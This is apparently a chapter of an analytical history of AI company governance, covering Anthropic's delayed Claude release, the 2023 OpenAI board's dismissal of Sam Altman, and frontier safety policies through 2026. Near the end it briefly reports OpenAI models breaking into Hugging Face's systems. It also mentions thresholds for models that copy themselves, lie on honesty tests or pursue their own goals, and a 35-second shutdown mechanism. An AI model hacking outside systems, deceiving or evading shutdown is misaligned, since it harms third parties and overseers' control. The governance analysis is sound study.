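The timing favours Amodei's account, because Anthropic released Claude soon after a rival had narrowed the gap. But the same months also gave the company time to build a product, so the timing is not conclusive. The founders' beliefs are still the best single explanation of why Anthropic did not try even a small public release in 2022, although practical limits may explain part of the delay.

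Concern for its brand can explain why Google held back its chatbot for years. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told employees that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, a risk that small start-ups did not face, according to Gizmodo. A shortage of computing power or product staff can't explain the refusal, since Google had plenty of both. Founders' fears about AI are also a poor explanation, since Larry Page had dismissed such fears and Pichai was a hired manager.

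Google abandoned its caution when it faced competition. Executives ordered one of its teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to an internal memo that Fortune (2023) describes. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built partly on LaMDA's technology. Google said there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect.

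ChatGPT is the hardest of the three to judge. If Lightcap remembers correctly, the executives were divided and Altman's enthusiasm helped decide the matter, so one founder's outlook would have tipped the decision to release it. But Lightcap spoke a year later, when ChatGPT's success had made the bold choice look wise. The outlook he described also concerned trying out products rather than safety. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", a prediction about how people would use computers.

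The launch seems inconsistent with another belief that OpenAI's founders had held. Zilis testified that Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had all agreed early on that one should avoid starting an arms race (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). They may have abandoned this belief by 2022, or kept it and failed to see that it applied. The betting pool suggests the second, since people who expected at most 100,000 users would not have expected to change the plans of Google and Microsoft.

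Amodei and Altman may therefore have differed more in what they predicted than in what they feared. Fear of a race can lead a founder to hold back a release only if the founder expects a race to follow. Anthropic's team thought its chatbot was astonishing, while OpenAI's executives doubted that theirs was useful.

### What Anthropic's delay cost and what it gained

Perrigo estimates that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". Amodei said in 2026 that it had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably given away the lead in consumer AI. Both estimates assume that Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, and nobody at OpenAI had foreseen ChatGPT's success. Amodei also has a reason to describe the cost as high, since a larger sacrifice makes a better story about the company. Anthropic still grew despite the delay, and by 2024 it had around 500 employees and had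 raised more than $7 billion.

Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community took Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. That reputation is useful to Anthropic, which recruits from that community.

Amodei makes a modest claim about how much the delay slowed others, saying that "probably the world gained a few months." ChatGPT launched about three months after he decided to hold Claude back. The delay postponed the frenzy that followed by about that long if Claude would have set off the same one, and not at all if Claude would have attracted little notice.

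Sceptics of such restraint argue that when several companies have the same technology, the least cautious one determines when it is released. Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He said the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Anthropic's critics go further and object to it building such models at all, because this adds to the competitive pressure even when the company is slow to release them. Some readers of Anthropic's 2023 statement suspected that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude and sped up ChatGPT's release. That is conjecture, but withholding a model could fail to prevent a race in this way.

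One reply is that even a short delay is worth having. Suppose three companies could each release a chatbot, and each has an 80% chance of holding back in any given quarter, independently of the others. The chance that nobody releases one in that quarter is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the first release comes after an average of 1/(1 − 0.51), or about 2.0 quarters. If one company resolves never to go first, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, and the average wait to about 2.8 quarters. That company's restraint delays the first release by a little over two months on average. The delay would be longer if the other companies felt less hurried as a result, and shorter if they saw a chance to release first.

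A second reply is that holding back a product can show rivals and governments that a company is serious about safety. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Toner worked, examined how AI companies and governments can make their intentions believable. It pointed to costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. Any company can announce that safety comes first, but an insincere one would be reluctant to give up a market. Such signals could make later agreements easier by giving each side more reason to trust the other. The signal was weak in 2022, however, because few people outside Anthropic knew what it had declined to release.

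ChatGPT's launch also alerted regulators to the risks that Amodei had worried about for years, which weakens the case for delay. In July 2023 he testified about those risks before the US Senate. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo about holding Claude back, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

Anthropic's leaders concluded that waiting made sense only until another company released a chatbot. Amodei summed up their reasoning in 2026: "Okay, the arms race has kicked off. So now we can release our model." He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that companies would no longer face such a dilemma. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. In 2026 it again faced the question of holding a model back, and it limited the release of Mythos.

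Pichai wrote to Google employees in February 2023 that some of the company's best products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. Shazeer had already concluded that he and De Freitas would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". OpenAI's employees printed "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. Its outside directors were less pleased, and Toner later said Altman's resistance to board oversight was one of her reasons for voting to dismiss him.

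## 2023: the OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman and loses

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its outside directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter almost a year earlier. The board had the legal right to dismiss him without any shareholder's consent. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

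### How four votes became a majority

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody took their places. The remaining six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and president), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders who held no shares in OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner.

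Four votes were enough for a majority because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Sutskever took his complaints to the three outsiders, who asked him for screenshots to support them. He sent them a 52-page memo in a self-deleting email. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. A second memo criticised Brockman. Sutskever kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make them disappear.

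Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

The majority was also fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her position with Altman and at one point supported removing her. If an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. That gave the four directors in the majority a reason to hurry, although Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience.

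All four signed the decision on 16 November, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman had no chance to answer the accusations first.

### Five days in November

The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to stay on as president, but he resigned a few hours later. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more employees resigned that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

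By Saturday the board was under pressure from investors and staff to take the two men back. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup". The remaining executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

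Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about this, but he recalled that the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. The proposal bears some resemblance to the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, but nothing in his testimony suggests that anyone invoked that promise.

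On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati had helped supply the evidence against Altman, and Brockman later said she was the only manager who knew of the dismissal beforehand. But she had also been in touch with Altman since his removal. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). She said that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reports.

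Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. That day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. Fan and Nguyen list Murati and Jason Kwon, a senior executive and former general counsel, among the first signatories. Sutskever signed too. The employees told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Hurd and the software executive Bret Taylor. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. By Field's count, the number of signatures later passed 750, so the estimate of 700 employees must have been somewhat low.

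Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Neither he nor Brockman would sit on the board for the time being. Taylor would chair it, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join. Only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. The staff did not get everything they had asked for.

### Valuable shares and a rival employer

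The board kept its legal power throughout. The directors could have refused every demand, and no court or shareholder was about to overrule them. They gave way because they could choose the chief executive but could not stop people from leaving, and almost everything that made the position valuable depended on those people.

Those people had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so for many employees this was the first chance to turn years of pay into cash. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

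An engineer who hopes to sell $2 million of shares loses $1.4 million in expected value (0.70 × $2 million) if the chance that the sale goes through falls from 95% to 25% over a weekend. Reinstating Altman is the quickest way to get it back. Signing a letter that threatens resignation carries almost no risk, especially when nearly everyone else is signing and another employer has promised a job. Leaving would be riskier, since it could make the OpenAI shares worthless. The staff therefore did best if they threatened to leave and never had to do it.

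This incentive doesn't prove that they acted out of greed. Many had worked closely with Altman for years, and the board had given them no reason for his removal that they could check. Loyalty, fear for the company and financial interest were all reasons to sign the letter, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

The threat also depended on Microsoft. It had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Neither Microsoft, which had no seat on the nonprofit's board, nor the other investors could vote on Altman's job. But they could withhold money, and Microsoft could hire the staff, give them computers and let them continue much the same work.

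One can describe the directors' choice in a simple model. Suppose they value an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive at 1, OpenAI under Altman at *a*, and an abandoned OpenAI at *d*. If *p* is the chance that the staff really leave, then refusing to give way is the better choice when

(1 − p) + p·d > a, which is the same as p < (1 − a)/(1 − d).

If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, the directors should hold out only if they think the chance of a mass departure is below about 56%. After 670 signatures, few people would have put it that low. Toner's remark about the mission makes sense if the directors thought an abandoned OpenAI was no worse than one under Altman. In that case *d* would be at least as large as *a*, and they could hold out however likely a mass departure was.

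Microsoft's offer weakened the board because it made employees more likely to leave and made their departure worse from a cautious director's standpoint. Even if the board had closed OpenAI, the same people would have built the same kind of model at a company with no nonprofit above it.

The episode suggests that oversight of AI companies may be weaker than it looks, as Stokel-Walker (2026) argues in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, but OpenAI's board might have done better with more preparation. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", so the directors had no plan for a revolt. Secrecy had protected their majority until the vote, but it also kept them from winning over the executives, warning Microsoft or gathering evidence they could publish. When Murati asked for a fuller explanation, they were already losing the support of the people they needed to explain themselves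 to.

### The disputed safety approvals

Several of the directors' complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release. It was unconnected to the board of directors. Its procedures were immature, though Toner testified that they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, because there was no clear way to test them for safety. The Deployment Safety Board was the check that OpenAI had, although its approval did not guarantee that a model was safe.

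The first dispute arose in the winter of 2022, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. Musk's lawyer later showed Sutskever the article when Sutskever testified.

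At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey writes that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test at a six-hour board meeting, and that the outside directors learned of it from an employee who stopped one of them afterward. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Because Microsoft ran the test, the charge against Altman is mainly that he failed to report it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the trial, said the point was to have good safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

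The accusation about the third incident is the most serious because it involves a specific false statement. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, and she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, adds that she had checked with Kwon, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board.

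Reports of her testimony often mention only "a new AI model", but according to the court record it was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. Sutskever's memo had a section on Altman "lying to Mira" about Kwon's opinion of the safety board's role. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about that section, called it "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Some press accounts place the Turbo dispute in India, probably by confusing it with the earlier test.

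Sutskever could not confirm the story. He had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman opposed a review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his mind.

In his reported answers in court, Altman addressed his honesty in general but not the Turbo accusation. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he said "I believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy. DW reports that he told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and Daily Journal reports that he conceded he had occasionally lied. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* quotes a filing in which his lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated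 allegations".

That leaves one witness with direct knowledge, whose account has a plausible innocent explanation. Kwon may have given a qualified opinion that Altman heard as permission, or may have told the two of them different things. By Murati's own account, she also made sure the model was reviewed, so the incident is better evidence of a weakness in the process than of harm to the public. If a chief executive can exempt a model from review by reporting what the lawyers think, the review depends on someone like Murati asking them.

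### The directors' reasons and the outside review

The former directors have attributed the dismissal to what they called a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" and said that directors doubted what Altman was telling them. She feared that the nonprofit was coming to control the business in name only, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

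In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the review but not the report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", finances or statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry.

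These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. The directors said that they could not do their job if managers misinformed them, and they felt misinformed about safety board approvals, among other things. They did not say that a particular model was too dangerous to release. A lawyer could therefore describe the dispute as a matter of trust, while a director could describe it as a matter of safety. Murati described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management.

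The review also vindicates Altman less than its outcome suggests. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, so the directors did dismiss him because they thought he lacked candour. The published summary contains no verdict on whether they were right. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but the board never had to show that it did, since WilmerHale agreed that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

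Each source had a different view of events, and nearly all had something to gain or lose.

| Source | Could know directly | Could not know directly | Interest in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | What Altman and Kwon each told her | What Altman and Kwon said to each other | Now runs a competing AI company |
| Sutskever | His own dealings with Altman | The Turbo exchange, which he had from Murati | Voted for the dismissal, later backed Altman's return, still owns OpenAI shares |
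| Toner and McCauley | What managers told the board | Most of the company's daily work | Voted for the dismissal and lost their seats |
| WilmerHale | Documents and witnesses' answers | Unrecorded conversations, except through witnesses | Hired by the board that had taken over when Altman returned |
| Altman | What he said and meant | What colleagues told the directors in secret | His position and reputation |

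When OpenAI's lawyer asked about the special committee and named Taylor and Summers, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Still, a finding that Altman had lied would have forced the new directors to reopen the deal that put them on the board. No court has decided whether he lied either, because *Musk v. Altman* ended on the statute of limitations.

The dismissal is weak evidence that a founder's beliefs about AI changed a safety decision. Sutskever meets the condition on stated belief because he had told Altman as early as 2017 that he could not fully trust Altman's judgement. He meets the condition on authority because the board could not have dismissed Altman in 2023 without his vote. But he also complained in the memo that Altman had undermined him personally and set Pachocki against him. An ordinary struggle among executives explains his vote about as well as fear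 of what Altman might do with powerful AI.

### Whether staff can act as a check

The revolt could be a reason for hope. Employees with no vote on the board reversed its most important decision in less than a week. Perhaps they could also overrule a reckless chief executive, which would give an AI company a check on its leaders that doesn't depend on its charter.

This argument has some merit, because employees see far more of a company than outside directors do. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and Toner lived at least partly in Washington. If almost everyone who works for a chief executive wants him back, that is some evidence that he runs the company well. Staff also have a power that a leader cannot remove simply by changing the bylaws. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman used it against Musk, who could not build his version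 of OpenAI without them.

But in 2023 the staff used their power to defeat the only body with the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. They also knew less than the directors about the matter in dispute. An engineer could judge Altman as a manager, but would rarely know what he had told the board about a safety approval, and the board did not explain. Refusing to sign the letter was not easy either, because an employee who refused would stand out among colleagues whose savings seemed to depend on it, and would probably have to keep working for Altman if it succeeded.

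The staff's threat to leave also worked because nearly the whole company made it. Employees worried about safety are usually a minority, whom a company can replace. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, for example, Altman stayed in charge. For staff to restrain a leader on safety grounds, most of them would have to know of the danger, agree that it mattered more than the value of their shares, and have somewhere else to work. In 2023 Microsoft met the last condition by offering them jobs. A rival might make a similar offer in future, but it would be hiring people to build AI, not to slow it down.

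Staff can therefore act as a check on any director or founder who threatens what most employees want to protect. In November 2023 that included the company, their colleagues and a large payment from a share sale. A chief executive would have had much more reason to fear a letter signed by 700 employees after endangering that sale than after putting the public at risk to raise the share price.

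## 2023 to 2026: written safety policies and who has the last word

When Sam Altman and OpenAI's directors fell out over safety approvals in 2023, outsiders could not look up which models needed approval or who could waive it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy at about the same time, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which limited the development and release of models by level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

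Such a policy sets a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Staff test what the model can do and compare the results with a threshold, the level of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons. Someone then recommends for or against release, and someone makes the decision. The policies cover only the most serious risks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

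### One model at two companies

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model called Heron and wants to start selling it in June. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what should happen next. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Staff first run automated tests of Heron's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. Suppose the agreed warning sign is a score of 60% on the biology tests, and Heron scores 70%. The staff report this to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms.

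The score alone does not settle whether Heron has crossed the threshold, and the group can ask for a laboratory study or outside testers before it judges. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If the group finds that Heron has reached High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Staff describe the planned safeguards in another report, and the group judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

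Suppose testers keep getting past Heron's filters, and the group recommends waiting until September. The chief executive or the designated person can still release Heron in June and accept the remaining risk. OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. The board of directors can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, can also halt a release. But the framework guarantees the committee only "visibility into processes" and sets no deadline for telling it about a particular launch.

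At Anthropic, Heron would fall under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The company's experts would assess the model, and Heron's filters would have to be at least as strong as those Anthropic already uses against weapons-related requests. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions based on these assessments. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models as a whole. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on any plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, only afterwards.

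There is one exception. Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, after comments from colleagues and usually outsiders |
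| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who may overrule | Board of directors | Board and Trust, where the case rests largely on rivals' risks; the policy states no veto otherwise |
| Who must be told | Board committee, in general terms; staff on request; the public, for major releases | Board and Trust after approval; at least 200 employees in full; other staff and the public with redactions |
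| Who can change the policy | Chief executive or a designated person, on the group's advice | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust |

Stokel-Walker found it unclear from Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Anthropic's safety policy is clearer about catastrophic risks, requiring two people to sign off. One is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Anthropic gave to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024. While a founder holds that post, both signatures come from members of the leadership group. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

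The companies differ most clearly in the last row. OpenAI's chief executive can change the rules that apply to his own decisions unless the board steps in, whereas Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval first.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The policies that the other three companies published in 2025 were vaguer about who decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and earlier warning thresholds that give staff time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the case. The framework lists several councils that might do this but does not specify which of them prevails. Google also aims to inform governments if a model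 poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not managed to reduce.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta stops developing a model if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the danger. If the model would only make a catastrophe significantly easier, Meta keeps it in-house. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk with other reviewers, and a leadership team approves the model or asks for more work.

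xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has the most precise limits. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions about dangerous weapons and the like, and should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a honesty test called MASK. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each kind of danger, but did not say who decides on a release. The second limit is a reminder that a precise threshold can also be a lax one, since a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

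In these documents, none of the three companies gave its board an explicit right to overrule a release or said who must approve changes to the rules. A leader at any of them could probably follow the policy exactly and still make much the same decisions as before.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

Companies have rewritten these policies repeatedly, and a rewrite can matter more than any single release because it changes the requirements for every later model. On 15 April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model manipulates people's views on a large scale, under the framework and moved it to its ordinary usage rules, arguing that the problem needs solutions across society and does not meet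 the definition of severe harm.

The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

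Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that dropping to 60% adds little danger. It would still meet the last condition, because its filters would be more protective than the rival's. A third company could then make the same argument. OpenAI included that condition to avoid what it called "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does stop OpenAI from going below its rival. But it still lets every other developer weaken its safeguards most of the way to the level of the least careful one.

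There is a reasonable case for the clause. Strict filters also turn away honest biologists, and they add little safety if people can easily get the same help from a rival's model. The case is weaker when the rival's model is harder to use, or when the rival might soon repair its filters. OpenAI would judge all of this itself. Its framework does not name anyone who pushed for the clause, but it states that a rival's unguarded model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

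### Anthropic gives up its commitment to stop

Anthropic's first policy was stricter. It matched safeguards to levels of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic later removed the commitment to pause.

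Accounts differ on when Anthropic removed the commitment. *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), dates the removal to 2025. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists the complete rewrite, version 3.0, under 24 February 2026.

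Since then Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control, but Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions.

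Suppose two rivals are about to finish comparable models, and one is careful and the other careless. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be alone in the lead and not every competitor would be safe. This is also roughly the situation in which a company would feel the most pressure to keep going. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but its leaders would decide.

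Anthropic's main argument is that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledged that he pushed for the change, Huxiu reports. Kaplan reportedly saw no benefit in stopping training. *Three Trustees With No Equity Refused the Pentagon. Now Shareholders Are Next* (Parallax, 2026) adds that Karnofsky reportedly argued inside the company that the strict commitment put pressure on teams to downplay how capable their models were. Parallax is a blog written by an AI, so this is weak evidence that he said it, but the argument deserves attention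 because it would apply to any company with a similar rule.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A critic can say that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to constrain the company, though a defender can answer that the rule depended on a measurement nobody knew how to make. The immediate stakes were also lower than the timing suggests, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and would not have triggered an automatic halt.

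Smaller revisions raise the same question. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models, known as ASL-3, no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from theft. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may well have been sound, but outsiders have little reason to take that on trust, because Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it.

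### Binding thresholds or leaders' judgement

People write safety rules in advance because they expect to be under pressure later. A founder who does not yet have a dangerous model or a large business can see clearly that a launch worth billions will be tempting. If the rule only requires the founder to weigh the risks and benefits when the time comes, it adds paperwork but leaves the decision to the founder, who is by then under that pressure. Flexible rules also take effective control away from the staff who run the tests. If they find that a model has crossed a threshold, the chief executive can consider the finding and still launch, whereas a strict rule would stop the launch.

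Flexible policies are also harder to enforce, because fewer actions clearly violate them. Anyone could have checked whether Anthropic had paused after missing a required safeguard, but showing that a chief executive weighed a model's benefits wrongly is much harder.

The counterargument is that people who write rules before they understand the technology get them wrong. Anthropic's experience with its first policy partly supports this. It had promised to test its models every three months, but found that this schedule led teams to test often rather than well. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It extended the interval to six months. The 2023 policy would also have required stronger safeguards once a model reached a set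 level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own, but Anthropic decided that this level did not need them. If that was right, the original rule would have been a large burden with little safety benefit, though Anthropic was judging a restriction on itself.

The objection attributed to Karnofsky goes further, because it implies that a strict rule can corrupt the evidence it depends on. Suppose that staff recognise and report a share *h* of dangerous models when a report has no automatic consequence, and a smaller share *s* when every report stops a launch. Suppose also that leaders act on a share *a* of the reports they receive. A strict rule then stops *s* of the dangerous models and a flexible rule stops *h·a*, so the flexible rule is safer only if

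a > s/h.

If *h* is 80% and *s* is 30%, flexibility is worth it only if leaders act on more than 37.5% of the warnings. If pressure reduces honest reporting only from 80% to 70%, they must act on more than 87.5%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the two sides would have to find out how much strict rules distort reporting and how often leaders hold back a product when nothing forces them to.

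A company could also keep the strict rule but have outside testers, rather than the people whose launch depends on the result, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The testers would need deep access to the model and an income that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI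 confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

Pausing a large training run is expensive, so the threshold may have influenced OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause both to Astra's test results and to an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A company might well have paused after such an incident without any written policy. The rule also let OpenAI decide when to resume, since a halt ends once the company has specified safeguards that meet its own standard. In November it announced further measures, including training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表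 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

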